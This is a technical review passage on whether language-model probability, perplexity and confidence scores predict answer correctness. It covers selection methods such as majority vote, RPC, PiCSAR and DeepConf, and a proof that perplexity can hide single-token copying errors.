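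Other kinds of confidence may depend less on difficulty. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports results for four models that stated their confidence in words on nine benchmarks. With difficulty held constant, stated confidence still separated right attempts from wrong ones, with an average AUROC of 0.74. Difficulty therefore doesn't explain every relationship between confidence and correctness, but this result is only weak evidence about perplexity, which is a different score.

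### Accuracy and the strength of the signal

Probability predicted correctness better where models were more accurate. Across all their models, methods and benchmarks, Zenn and Geiping found that the within-dataset correlation rose with accuracy, with $r = 0.66$ for base models and $r = 0.59$ for post-trained models. At low accuracy, the correlation for base models was often negative, so selecting the most probable answers could lower accuracy further. They note that this is a problem for models that train on their own high-probability answers.

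These two coefficients describe a trend among correlations, not how well probability predicts whether a single answer is correct. The points also cluster by benchmark. MATH500 and IFEval differ in many ways besides accuracy, so differences between tasks may explain part of the trend.

Plaut and colleagues found a similar link in a simpler setting. They gave 14 chat models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and asked for only the letter of the answer. They used the probability the model assigned to that letter as its confidence score, which avoids most complications of answer length and wording. Across the models, average accuracy and average AUROC had a correlation of 0.83.

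| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.3% | 0.694 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67.2% | 0.599 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

SOLAR is an exception, with higher accuracy than Llama 3 8B but a much weaker signal. Most of the models were overconfident, and accuracy had no clear relationship with calibration error ($r = -0.21$, $p = 0.47$). A later version of *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* covers 15 models and reaches the same conclusions.

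One likely reason for the link is that a model must have learned some of the answers before its confidence can separate those from its guesses. If it guesses on every question, its correct answers are luck, and their probabilities need not differ from those of its wrong answers. A model that has learned half the answers can give those high probability and spread its probability more evenly on the other questions. This explanation concerns differences between questions. Plaut and colleagues' experiment can't separate these from differences between answers to the same question, because each model gave only one answer to each version of a question.

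Zenn and Geiping found a similar trend among repeated answers. The more of a model's 32 responses to a prompt were correct, the more positive the correlation between probability and correctness tended to be, though the results varied widely. This may be because, when a model usually makes the same mistake on a problem, a rare correct solution can be less probable than the usual wrong one, as in Krestnikov's experiments with a false rule. Choosing the most probable answer would then work best on problems the model already tends to get right, where there is less room to improve accuracy.

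### Total probability, length and perplexity

Zenn and Geiping used total log-probability in their main results, so their findings may not apply to perplexity. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions, so total log-probability could fall as problems get harder just because the solutions are longer, even if the model predicted the tokens of long and short solutions equally well.

Bao and colleagues found that solutions tended to be longer for harder problems, even among problems that a model had solved correctly. For these problems, length had an average rank correlation of 0.54 with difficulty, compared with 0.14 for token entropy. A filter based on total log-probability would therefore tend to remove correct solutions to harder problems.

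*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) reports that some automatic measures of correctness used to test these scores favor short responses. Total probability does too, so the two can agree just because both depend on length. This is less of a concern in mathematics, where a program checks only the final answer. Dividing by length, as perplexity does, removes only some of the length bias, according to *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025).

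In an appendix, Zenn and Geiping repeat much of their analysis with average log-probability per token, which ranks answers in the same order as perplexity. The Spearman correlations within each dataset barely changed, so length alone doesn't explain why more probable answers were more often correct across problems, or why the correlation was negative for base models on IFEval. The binned Pearson correlations generally moved closer to 1 or −1.

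The switch to average log-probability made more difference in the comparisons between settings and methods. The results for beam search changed most, probably because it produced much longer texts than the other methods. Some comparisons moved toward a positive relationship between probability and accuracy and others moved away from one, so the relationship still had no consistent direction. The appendix doesn't redo the analysis of repeated answers to one prompt, so the 59.0% from Taubenfeld and colleagues is more direct evidence about perplexity at that level.

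### Larger models and longer reasoning

Zenn and Geiping limited each response to 3,072 tokens because two of their decoding methods need a lot of computation. Current reasoning models often write far more than that before they answer. The limit may also have strengthened some of the correlations, because a response cut off before its final answer counts as wrong and, since it is long, will usually have a low total log-probability.

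They also ran the Qwen3 models in reasoning mode under the same token limit. The models often ran out of tokens before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell on three of the six benchmarks. They report only accuracy and length for these runs, so their study doesn't show how probability relates to correctness in long reasoning.

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, fill much of this gap. They tested five reasoning models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, on questions from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. Each model generated 512 responses to each question, with a limit of at least 32,768 tokens per response, for a total of more than 660,000 responses.

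Their closest score to perplexity is the average log-probability of the most probable token at each step. Perplexity instead uses the token that the model generated, so the two rank responses identically only if the model always generates its most probable token. Another score is negative entropy, and a third is the logit gap, which is the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the twentieth most probable.

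The table shows averages over the models and benchmarks, and 0.5 is chance in every column. The first column is the ordinary AUROC over all responses pooled together. The second is the probability that, of two questions, the one the model answers correctly more often has the higher average score. The third is the same probability after removing questions that a model always got right or always got wrong. The last column compares right and wrong responses to the same question.

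| Score | All responses pooled | Between questions | Between questions with mixed results | Within a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top token | 0.697 | 0.659 | 0.606 | 0.528 |
| Negative entropy | 0.707 | 0.664 | 0.608 | 0.532 |
| Logit gap | 0.799 | 0.740 | 0.666 | 0.615 |

The top token's log-probability was barely better than guessing at separating correct from incorrect responses to the same question, with an AUROC of 0.528. Its pooled AUROC of 0.697 makes it look more useful because about 99% of the pairs compared contain responses to different questions.

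Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves, since removing them lowered the between-question figure from 0.659 to 0.606. For the logit gap, the remaining difference was small enough to be due to chance.

For the top token's log-probability, the within-question figure was 0.667 for Gemma 4-E4B, the least accurate of the five models, and between 0.47 and 0.51 for the other four. Gemma 4-26B, the most accurate, had the lowest figure. This is the opposite of what we would expect from the link between accuracy and signal strength. But the within-question comparison includes only questions that a model sometimes gets wrong, and for a very accurate model those are few and probably unusual.

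Information about difficulty and correctness came from different parts of the response. The top token's log-probability was a better predictor of which questions a model would tend to get right when measured over the first 1,000 tokens than over the whole response (0.709 compared with 0.659). The last 1,000 tokens were better for separating right from wrong responses to the same question (0.585 compared with 0.528). Averaging over a long solution therefore combines an early signal about the question's difficulty with a weaker, later signal about the answer's correctness.

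A solution's perplexity also depends on the kinds of tokens it contains. In Zhou, Zhu and colleagues' data, the most probable token had an average log-probability of −0.26 where the model wrote ordinary words and −0.02 where it wrote digits. If the model always wrote its most probable token, these would correspond to perplexities of about 1.30 and 1.02. A solution that is mostly arithmetic can therefore have lower perplexity than one that explains each step in words, even if the arithmetic is wrong.

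## Choosing among several sampled solutions

A model that solves a problem only some of the time can attempt it repeatedly, but someone then has to pick one answer. The standard method is majority vote, also called self-consistency, which takes the most common final answer and ignores the model's probabilities. It can require a lot of computation. According to *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025), majority vote raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, but this took 511 extra solutions per question and 100 million extra tokens.

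The model's probabilities take almost no extra computation to obtain, so researchers have tried to use them to choose better answers or reduce the number of samples needed. But right and wrong solutions to the same problem often have similar probabilities, which limits how much these methods can help.

### Estimation error and model error

Zhou and colleagues treat each method as a way of estimating a confidence for a candidate answer, which should ideally be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Let $P(a)$ be the probability that the model ends in final answer $a$, counting every solution it could write. Let $c(a)$ be 1 if $a$ is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let $\hat P(a)$ be an estimate from $n$ samples. If the estimate equals $P(a)$ on average, its expected squared error has two parts:

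$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P(a)-c(a))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P(a)-P(a))^2\big] + \big(P(a)-c(a)\big)^2$$

The first part is the estimation error, which shrinks as the number of samples grows. The second is the model error, which more samples can't reduce. If a model reaches the right answer 60% of the time, the model error for that answer is $(0.6-1)^2 = 0.16$.

Majority vote estimates $P(a)$ by the share of samples that end in $a$:

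$$\hat P_{\text{vote}}(a) = \frac{\text{number of samples ending in } a}{n}$$

Its estimation error is $P(a)(1-P(a))/n$, so ten times as many samples make it ten times smaller.

The method that Zhou and colleagues call perplexity scores each solution $s$ by its total probability $p(s)$:

$$\hat p(s) = \begin{cases} p(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is among the samples} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

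It then picks the most probable solution. With $c(s)$ equal to 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the expected squared error is

$$(1-p(s))^n\,p(s)\,\big(2c(s)-p(s)\big) + \big(p(s)-c(s)\big)^2$$

The factor $(1-p(s))^n$ is the chance that none of the $n$ samples is $s$. The model reports $p(s)$ exactly, so sampling the solution once is enough, whereas a vote has to estimate a frequency by counting. For a correct solution with probability 0.5, the first term is about 0.0007 after ten samples. The estimation error of a vote on a final answer with the same probability is 0.025. (For a wrong solution the first term is negative, because failing to sample it reduces the error.)

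This advantage almost disappears for long solutions. If each token of a 300-token solution has probability 0.9, the whole solution has a probability of about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, so $(1-p(s))^n$ is still very close to 1 with 128 samples. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that convergence slows when probabilities are low.

The model error is usually larger for a single solution than for a final answer because the right answer's probability is split among many solutions. A correct solution with probability 0.02 has a model error of 0.96, even if the model reaches the same final answer 60% of the time.

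Zhou and colleagues prove that the total model error of majority vote is never larger than that of the separate solutions, but they assume unlimited samples and a different wrong answer for every wrong solution. The second assumption fails when several wrong solutions reach the same answer. Suppose a model produces one correct solution with probability 0.4 and two such wrong solutions with probability 0.3 each. The total model error is 0.72 for the vote and 0.54 for the separate solutions. With enough samples, the vote picks the wrong answer, although the most probable solution is correct.

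### How RPC combines them

Zhou and colleagues' own method, RPC (Reasoning-pruning Perplexity Consistency), adds up the probabilities of different solutions that reach the same final answer. It works as follows:

1. Sample $n$ solutions and record the probability of each.
2. Fit a mixture of two Weibull distributions to these probabilities, one for a high group and one for a low group. Keep a solution if it more likely belongs to the high group, or if its probability is at least the average.
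3. For each final answer, add up the probabilities of the distinct solutions that remain.
4. Return the final answer with the largest total.

The paper's theory describes computing each answer's total first and then dropping answers with small totals, but the published algorithm removes individual solutions before computing the totals.

Here is an invented example, in which a model has to calculate 15% of 240. The right answer is 36.

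| Solution | Final answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36 | 0.12 |
| B | 36 | 0.10 |
| C | 32 | 0.16 |
| D | 3.6 | 0.01 |

The most probable solution, C, is wrong. The average probability is 0.0975, so RPC keeps A, B and C. It drops D if the fit places D in the low group. The probabilities total 0.22 for the answer 36 and 0.16 for the answer 32, so RPC returns 36. Keeping D wouldn't change the result, because its total is only 0.01.

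Majority vote also gets this example right, with two votes for 36 and one for each wrong answer. If D had also ended in 32, the vote would be tied, and the probability totals would correctly break the tie in favor of 36, 0.22 to 0.17. If instead C had a probability of 0.30, the totals would wrongly select 32, even though 36 would have more votes.

According to the theory, the summed score has the same model error as majority vote, and its estimation error shrinks exponentially as samples are added. The estimation error shrinks more slowly when the model has many ways of reaching an answer. If $k$ equally probable solutions lead to answer $a$, the chance that a given solution is missing from $n$ samples is $(1-P(a)/k)^n$. With $P(a)=0.6$, this chance is 11% after ten samples if there are three solutions, but still 96% after 64 samples if there are a thousand.

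### Results in mathematics

The main tests used InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, a model specialized in mathematics. They covered MATH, AIME problems from 1983 to 2024, MathOdyssey (advanced high school to olympiad level), and OlympiadBench (olympiad mathematics and physics). The model generated 64 solutions per problem on MATH and 128 on the others. The first three columns of numbers give accuracy, averaged over ten runs. The last two give the number of samples majority vote needed to reach its best accuracy and the number RPC needed to match it.

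| Benchmark | Perplexity alone | Majority vote | RPC | Samples, vote | Samples, RPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 46.99% | 50.57% | 51.95% | 64 | 32 |
| MathOdyssey | 27.35% | 28.25% | 31.62% | 112 | 32 |
| OlympiadBench | 7.27% | 11.07% | 11.14% | 128 | 64 |
| AIME | 5.96% | 9.40% | 9.74% | 128 | 48 |

RPC needed at most half as many samples as majority vote on all four benchmarks. This saving looks larger than the accuracy gains because majority vote improves very slowly once it has many samples. On OlympiadBench, RPC matched the vote's best result with half the samples, but with all 128 it was only 0.07 percentage points more accurate.

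Adding probabilities without removing any solutions helped less. It halved the number of samples needed on MATH but saved none on MathOdyssey or OlympiadBench. Zhou and colleagues also report that it halved the number on AIME, but the accuracy they give for that result is 9.00%, below the vote's 9.40%.

The gains varied between models. With DeepSeekMath-RL-7B, RPC beat majority vote by 0.01 to 0.57 points. With the smaller InternLM2-Math-Plus-1.8B, perplexity alone scored highest of the three on MathOdyssey, with 16.56%, compared with 16.35% for RPC and 14.52% for majority vote.

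Zhou and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 16 samples per problem. They computed the probability only over the response that follows the model's long reasoning. On AIME, perplexity alone scored 72.92%, majority vote 70.40% and RPC 76.47%. On MATH the three were within one point of each other.

The experiments may have used average token probabilities instead of the total probabilities that the theory describes. On AIME with InternLM2-Math-Plus-7B, choosing answers by perplexity alone was correct 6% of the time, and its calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 89 percentage points. Its average confidence must therefore have been around 95%. A long solution is very unlikely to have a total probability that high, but 95% is a normal average token probability and corresponds to a perplexity of about 1.05. If RPC used similar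 scores, every solution would have nearly the same weight, and adding the weights would be almost the same as counting votes. This would explain why removing solutions contributed so much of the gain.

### When plain majority vote does better

Zenn and Geiping compared a plain vote with one that weights each solution by its probability, using Qwen3 models on MATH500, GPQA and MMLU. The plain vote usually did better. They attribute this to the weak relationship between probability and correctness among repeated answers to one prompt.

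Weighting each vote by the solution's probability $p(s)$ also counts that probability twice, because the model already samples probable solutions more often. A solution's expected contribution is then proportional to $p(s)^2$. Suppose a model reaches the right answer through ten solutions with probability 0.06 each, and a wrong answer through one with probability 0.4. A plain vote favors the right answer by 0.6 to 0.4, but a weighted vote favors the wrong one, because $0.4^2 = 0.16$ is larger than $10 \times 0.06^2 = 0.036$.

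RPC's rule of counting each distinct solution once prevents this only if the model writes the same solution repeatedly. Long solutions seldom repeat word for word. Before any pruning, the expected contribution of a solution is

$$p(s)\big(1-(1-p(s))^n\big) \approx n\,p(s)^2$$

when $n\,p(s)$ is small. With total probabilities as weights, RPC would therefore have much the same bias as an ordinary weighted vote.

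Zenn and Geiping also took unweighted votes over solutions drawn by power sampling, which favors whole texts with high probability. These votes were mostly more accurate than ordinary majority vote on MATH500, where power sampling also produced better single answers. They were mostly less accurate on GPQA and MMLU. Weighting the votes by probability made no consistent difference.

The two sets of experiments differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement.

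| | RPC | Probability-weighted vote |
|---|---|---|
| Samples per problem | 64 or 128 in the main tests | Up to 32 |
| Sampling temperature | 1.0 | 0.25 |
| Removes improbable solutions | Yes | No |
| Models | Mostly specialized in mathematics | General-purpose Qwen3 |
| Benchmarks | Mostly competition mathematics | Mathematics, science and other subjects |

The temperature matters because a low temperature already favors probable tokens, and weighting the samples favors them further. RPC's advantage on MathOdyssey grew from 3.4 to 5.1 points when Zhou and colleagues raised the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1.

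The choice of benchmark probably doesn't fully explain the different results. RPC also beat majority vote on GPQA, by 44.09% to 43.00%, though with a model that Zenn and Geiping didn't use. RPC's removal of improbable solutions seems more important, since it accounts for much of RPC's gain and the weighted vote has no such step.

### Scoring the reasoning and the final answer separately

A solution's total probability mostly reflects its reasoning, because the final answer takes up only a few tokens. Ong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PiCSAR*, therefore measure the two separately. For a question $x$, reasoning $r$ and final answer $y$, their score is

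$$\text{score} = \log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid r, x, \text{instruction})$$

The first term, reasoning confidence, is the total log-probability of the reasoning. To compute the second, answer confidence, PiCSAR gives the model the finished reasoning with an instruction to output the final answer, then measures the probability of the answer the model had already reached. PiCSAR returns the highest-scoring solution without a vote.

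Ong and colleagues first plotted reasoning confidence and answer confidence for Llama-3.1-8B's solutions to MATH500 problems and divided the solutions at the median of each score. Accuracy was 71.7% when both scores were high and 31.6% when both were low. It was 62.2% when only reasoning confidence was high and 39.0% when only answer confidence was high. Accuracy varied more with reasoning confidence than with answer confidence, but this comparison mixes easy and hard problems.

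Their selection experiments compare solutions to the same problem. The table gives accuracy on MATH500 for models that answered without long reasoning. The larger sample was 16 solutions for the two biggest models and 32 for the others.

| Model | Vote, 6 samples | PiCSAR, 6 samples | Vote, larger sample | PiCSAR, larger sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 41.60% | 46.53% | 43.27% | 47.13% |
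| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.33% | 53.33% | 50.13% | 53.87% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 58.60% | 63.67% | 60.80% | 64.07% |
| Qwen3-8B | 73.00% | 73.67% | 72.27% | 73.40% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.93% | 77.00% | 76.27% | 75.93% |

PiCSAR helped the Gemma and Llama models considerably and the Qwen models very little. Even for Llama-3.1-8B, it left a lot of room for improvement, since at least one of the six sampled solutions was correct for 72.8% of the problems.

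The largest gains came from reasoning models. With six samples, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 61.11% with PiCSAR on AIME 2024, compared with 47.78% for majority vote, but the exam has only 30 problems, so the difference is four problems. Majority vote was also a weak baseline, less accurate than the average single solution in 7 of the 21 comparisons on reasoning models, perhaps because six samples often produce ties, which Ong and colleagues broke at random.

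The number of samples may also explain why choosing one probable solution beat majority vote here but usually lost to it in Zhou and colleagues' main tests, because majority vote's estimation error is more than ten times as large with six samples as with 64.

PiCSAR succeeds partly because total log-probability favors short solutions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the highest-scoring solutions averaged 16 sentences and were right 53.3% of the time, compared with 65 sentences and 44.2% for the lowest-scoring ones. But dividing reasoning confidence by length, which turns it into negative log-perplexity, gave better results in 20 of 40 comparisons, so neither version has a clear advantage overall.

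Ong and colleagues also had a different, often smaller, model calculate answer confidence, and accuracy hardly changed. They conclude that answer confidence measures how well the reasoning supports the answer, whichever model calculates it. Alternatively, accuracy may have hardly changed because answer confidence seldom affects which solution is chosen. Reasoning confidence adds up hundreds of log-probabilities, so differences in it can easily outweigh differences in answer confidence.

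Their appendix reports large gains from using PiCSAR scores as weights in a vote, which would be directly relevant to the dispute over weighting, but some of these figures can't be right. On TheoremQA, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the weighted vote for Llama-3.1-8B scored 41.5%, although only 37.8% of the questions had a correct solution among the samples. The voting results for Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B are also identical to the last digit.

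A confident solution with the right final answer may still contain poor reasoning. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) evaluates the reasoning in the most confident solutions from nine models on six benchmarks. Selecting by confidence improved reasoning quality in some cases and reduced it in others.

### Confidence near the end of a solution

An average over a whole solution can hide a short passage where the model was very uncertain. *Deep Think with Confidence* introduces a method, DeepConf, that measures confidence over smaller stretches of text. At each position $i$, it takes the $m$ most probable next tokens, with probabilities $P_i(1), \dots, P_i(m)$, and calculates

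$$C_i = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\log P_i(j)$$

A higher value means more confidence, because when the model strongly favors one token, the others have very low probabilities, and their negative logarithms raise the average. With $m=2$, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. Unlike perplexity, this score doesn't depend on which token the model generated.

DeepConf averages these values over groups of tokens. According to *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026), a solution's score can be its lowest group average, the average of its lowest 10% of groups, or the confidence of its final tokens. DeepConf can then weight votes by these scores, keep only the most confident solutions, or do both. It can also save tokens by stopping a solution once confidence falls too low, rather than finishing it before scoring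 it.

Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested where in a solution this kind of confidence is most informative. They took 1,200 questions from each of three benchmarks (GSM8K, MATH and the science and mathematics parts of MMLU) and used a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters to generate 128 solutions to each question. They then trained a small neural network, NeuralConf, to predict whether a solution was right using only its sequence of confidence values.

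When the network received only 64 consecutive values, it generally predicted correctness better from windows closer to the end. The final part of a solution also generally worked better than an equally long part from the beginning, so the advantage doesn't come from seeing more tokens. These comparisons pool different questions, so question difficulty could contribute to the result. When Zhou, Zhu and colleagues compared responses to the same question, later tokens were also more predictive, though the signal was weak even in the last 1,000 tokens.

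Better predictions of whether each solution was correct hardly changed the final vote. This table gives accuracy on 300 test questions per benchmark, with 128 solutions to each question. The tail score averages confidence over the last 2,048 tokens, and the percentage is the share of solutions the method kept.

| Method | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 93.33% | 94.67% | 81.67% |
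| Tail score, 90% kept | 93.67% | 94.67% | 82.00% |
| Tail score, 10% kept | 92.33% | 93.67% | 74.67% |
| Lowest 10% of groups, 90% kept | 93.67% | 94.67% | 81.33% |
| Lowest 10% of groups, 10% kept | 92.00% | 92.67% | 73.33% |
| NeuralConf | 94.07% | 94.93% | 82.40% |

NeuralConf beat majority vote by about two questions on GSM8K and MMLU and one on MATH. Unlike the other methods, it also needed an answer key for training.

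Keeping only the most confident tenth of the solutions lowered accuracy on every benchmark, by seven or eight points on MMLU. Liu and colleagues note that DeepConf's original tests started from 512 solutions and kept about 51, while their own kept about 13. Keeping so few solutions leaves few votes to outweigh any wrong ones that pass the filter.

The signal was also weaker on ReClor, a set of multiple-choice logic questions with plausible wrong options. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's confidence predicted correctness there only slightly better than chance. A 7-billion-parameter model did substantially better.

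### Wording that changes confidence

Some phrases in a model's reasoning are associated with its confidence but not with whether its answer is correct. Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for such phrases in the reasoning of nine models on 21,500 multiple-choice questions. They measured confidence much as PiCSAR's second term does, by adding "So, the answer is" after the reasoning and calculating the probability of the chosen option. They then used regression to find which words and phrases predicted that probability.

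For a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the words "looking", "option" and "perhaps" were associated with higher confidence, while "double check" and "make mistake" were associated with lower confidence. In a separate regression that predicted correctness, "looking" and "option" had coefficients of zero. If a confidence score drops whenever a model checks its work, choosing the most confident solution could discard some of the more careful ones.

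To test whether the phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told the models to avoid the five that most strongly predicted high confidence. Calibration error fell for seven of the nine models. They report in their abstract that this involved no loss of performance, but the accuracy of the Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 62.0% to 25.1%. They also told the models to use the phrases, which should have made calibration worse, but calibration improved for five of the nine. Some of the effect may therefore come from adding any instruction about wording.

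## Wrong predictions with near-zero perplexity: copying, parity and model selection

A single wrong token hardly changes the perplexity of a long solution, even if that token decides whether the answer is right. Suppose a model writes a 200-token solution and gives 199 of the tokens a probability of 0.98 each. The remaining token is a digit in the final answer, and the model gives the right digit a probability of 0.6 and a wrong digit 0.3. The table compares the solution containing the right digit, the one containing the wrong digit, and a correct solution in less familiar wording.

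| Solution | Token probabilities | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digit | 199 at 0.98, one at 0.3 | 1.026 |
| Right digit | 199 at 0.98, one at 0.6 | 1.023 |
| Right answer, less familiar wording | 200 at 0.9 | 1.11 |

The right digit is twice as probable as the wrong one, but averaging over 200 tokens reduces this to a difference of about 0.003 in perplexity. One unusual word elsewhere in the correct solution, with a probability of 0.49 instead of 0.98, would cancel the difference exactly. The solution in less familiar wording has a much higher perplexity than either, because a small drop in probability on every token raises perplexity more than a larger drop on one token. A wrong name or date in a factual answer can likewise have little effect on perplexity.

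Scoring only the digit would make the error easier to see, with perplexities of 3.33 for the wrong digit and 1.67 for the right one. But this requires knowing which token to score, and in a long derivation the mistake could be anywhere.

Veličković and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that averaging over tokens can hide an error almost completely. They also showed that averaging isn't the only problem, since perplexity can favor the less accurate of two models even when there is only one token to predict.

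### Copying a string of bits

The proof uses a task with an obvious right answer. The model receives a string of zeros and ones, followed by a stop symbol, and has to repeat the string exactly. It uses greedy decoding, so it always outputs the more probable bit.

The argument relies mainly on a continuity theorem that Pasten and colleagues published in 2025. It covers decoder-only Transformers, the architecture of most current language models, provided that their position embeddings (the numbers that encode where each token stands) meet a condition that most common designs satisfy. Under the theorem, if two inputs have the same length, end in the same symbol and differ in a small enough fraction of their positions, the model's next-token probabilities for them are nearly equal. One changed bit is a tenth of a ten-bit string but a millionth of a million-bit string, so its effect on the output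 becomes negligible as the string gets longer.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. Take a string $\alpha$ that the model copies correctly at every length, giving each correct bit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is small.
2. Flip one bit of $\alpha$, at any position, and call the new string $\beta$.
3. If the strings are long enough, continuity keeps every next-bit probability for $\beta$ within a small $\varepsilon$ of its value for $\alpha$.
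4. The model therefore still gives each bit of $\alpha$ a probability of at least $1-\gamma-\varepsilon$. As long as this is above one half, greedy decoding outputs $\alpha$.
5. The model was supposed to copy $\beta$, so its output is wrong in exactly one bit.

Veličković and colleagues then score the correct string, $\beta$, and not the model's wrong copy. At each position they take the probability of the correct bit, but the context contains the bits that the model itself has output so far. For a string $b$ of $N$ bits and greedy outputs $o_1, o_2, \dots$, the score is

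$$\text{log-perplexity}(b) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log T(b_k \mid b, o_1 \dots o_{k-1})$$

where $T$ is the model's probability for the next bit. At every position except the flipped one, the correct bit is also the bit the model outputs, so its probability is high. At the flipped position the correct bit has a low probability and adds a large penalty to the sum. The proof assumes that the computer's arithmetic keeps any single penalty below some maximum, $M$. The steps above then give

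$$\text{log-perplexity}(\beta) \le -\frac{N-1}{N}\log(1-\gamma-\varepsilon) + \frac{M}{N}$$

For example, let $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ both be 0.001 and let $M$ be 20, which corresponds to giving the correct bit a probability of about two in a billion. The perplexity can be as high as 1.11 with 200 bits, but it is at most 1.004 with 10,000 bits, even though the model is almost certain of a wrong bit.

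As the strings get longer, $\varepsilon$ and $M/N$ both shrink toward zero, which leaves $-\log(1-\gamma)$. The bound reaches zero only if $\gamma = 0$, meaning the model copies $\alpha$ with complete certainty. Language models usually compute probabilities with the softmax function, which gives a token a probability of exactly 1 only through rounding, so zero is a limiting case. With a confidence of 0.99 per bit, the bound on perplexity approaches 1.01.

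The usual way to compute perplexity puts the correct earlier bits in the context instead of the model's own output. Here this would add at most one more large penalty, just after the flipped bit, and averaging would hide that one too. The wrong copy also has low perplexity, since the model gives each of its bits, including the wrong one, a probability of at least $1-\gamma-\varepsilon$. The model's confidence would therefore not reveal the error.

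### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem proves that such failures exist, but not that they are common. It guarantees failures only on strings very close to $\alpha$. A 100-bit string has 100 neighbors that differ in one bit, out of about $10^{30}$ possible strings, and the theorem doesn't establish how the model does on the others. It also gives no figure for how long the strings must be, because that depends on how sensitive the model is to a changed token.

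The argument also requires a model that can reliably copy at least one string of each length; otherwise, its first step fails. The scores for $\alpha$ and $\beta$ become arbitrarily close as the strings grow, so no threshold will keep separating them, but the wrong prediction need not have lower perplexity than the right one. Copying also has exactly one correct output, unlike a mathematics problem, which has many correct solutions in different words.

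Another limitation is that the result assumes greedy decoding, while people often sample from a model's probabilities. Veličković and colleagues show that, with sampling, the chance of getting something other than $\alpha$ is at most $N\gamma$ when the input is $\alpha$ and at most $N(\gamma+\varepsilon)$ when the input is $\beta$. With 100 bits and $\gamma = 0.0001$, the model copies $\alpha$ correctly at least 99% of the time. If $N\varepsilon$ is also small, the model will usually output $\alpha$ for $\beta$ too, which is wrong. If $N\gamma$ is large, the bounds no longer guarantee that the model will reliably output $\alpha$ for either input.

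The sampling result therefore holds only for strings long enough for continuity to apply but not so long that random errors become likely. Continuity guarantees that $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the strings grow, but not that it shrinks fast enough to keep $N\varepsilon$ small, so for some models there may be no such range of lengths.

The same averaging also weakens training. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce log-perplexity, and the size of each adjustment depends on the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss changes as the parameters change. Veličković and colleagues show that if the loss on $\alpha$ goes to zero, the gradient on $\beta$ vanishes too. In one step of their proof, they claim that every prediction for $\beta$ converges to its target, which can't be true of the flipped bit. Their conclusion still holds because that bit's contribution is divided by $N$. A training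 method that averages over tokens would therefore have almost no signal to correct the mistake.

### Checks on a small Transformer and Gemma 3 4B

Veličković and colleagues tested the theory on a small Transformer they trained to copy strings of up to 16 bits, and on Gemma 3 4B, a general-purpose Google model they prompted to copy strings. In both cases, $\alpha$ was a string of zeros and $\beta$ was the same string with a 1 at the end.

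As the strings got longer, the model's probabilities for the two inputs grew more alike. The lowest probability it gave to any bit of $\alpha$ stayed high at most lengths, while its probability of finishing $\beta$ correctly fell sharply. The log-perplexities of the two strings also got closer, as the theorem predicts.

The results for Gemma were noisier. Its vocabulary contains far more than two bits and a stop symbol, and it sometimes gave high probability to a new line or to ending its turn before the copy was complete. Veličković and colleagues attribute this partly to the model's difficulty with counting. The checks use only one pair of strings, and a long run of zeros may be harder to keep track of than more varied text. The checks show that the effect can occur at practical lengths, but they don't measure how often it occurs in ordinary use.

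Some evidence suggests a similar problem in long documents. Veličković and colleagues cite earlier work in which models had low perplexity on a document overall but failed to retrieve information from the middle of it. They add that LongPPL, an alternative that scores only selected tokens, wouldn't necessarily have the same smoothing problem.

### When the more accurate model has higher perplexity

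To separate confidence from averaging, Veličković and colleagues also consider a model that makes one prediction at a time, choosing between two options. It always gives its chosen option the same probability, $1-\gamma$, and it is right a fraction $a$ of the time. When it is right, the correct option had probability $1-\gamma$. When it is wrong, the correct option had only $\gamma$. Its log-perplexity over many questions is therefore

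$$L = -a\log(1-\gamma) - (1-a)\log\gamma$$

Now suppose that a second model is more confident, so that $\gamma$ falls to $\gamma'$. Setting the two log-perplexities equal gives the accuracy the second model needs to match the first:

$$a' = \frac{L+\log\gamma'}{\log\gamma'-\log(1-\gamma')}$$

Start with a model that is right half the time and has a confidence of 0.6. Its log-perplexity is 0.714. For a second model with a confidence of 0.9, the formula gives

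$$a' = \frac{0.714-2.303}{-2.303+0.105} \approx 0.72$$

The second model needs an accuracy of about 72% to have the lower perplexity. If it is right 70% of the time, someone selecting by perplexity would instead choose a model that does no better than a coin flip.

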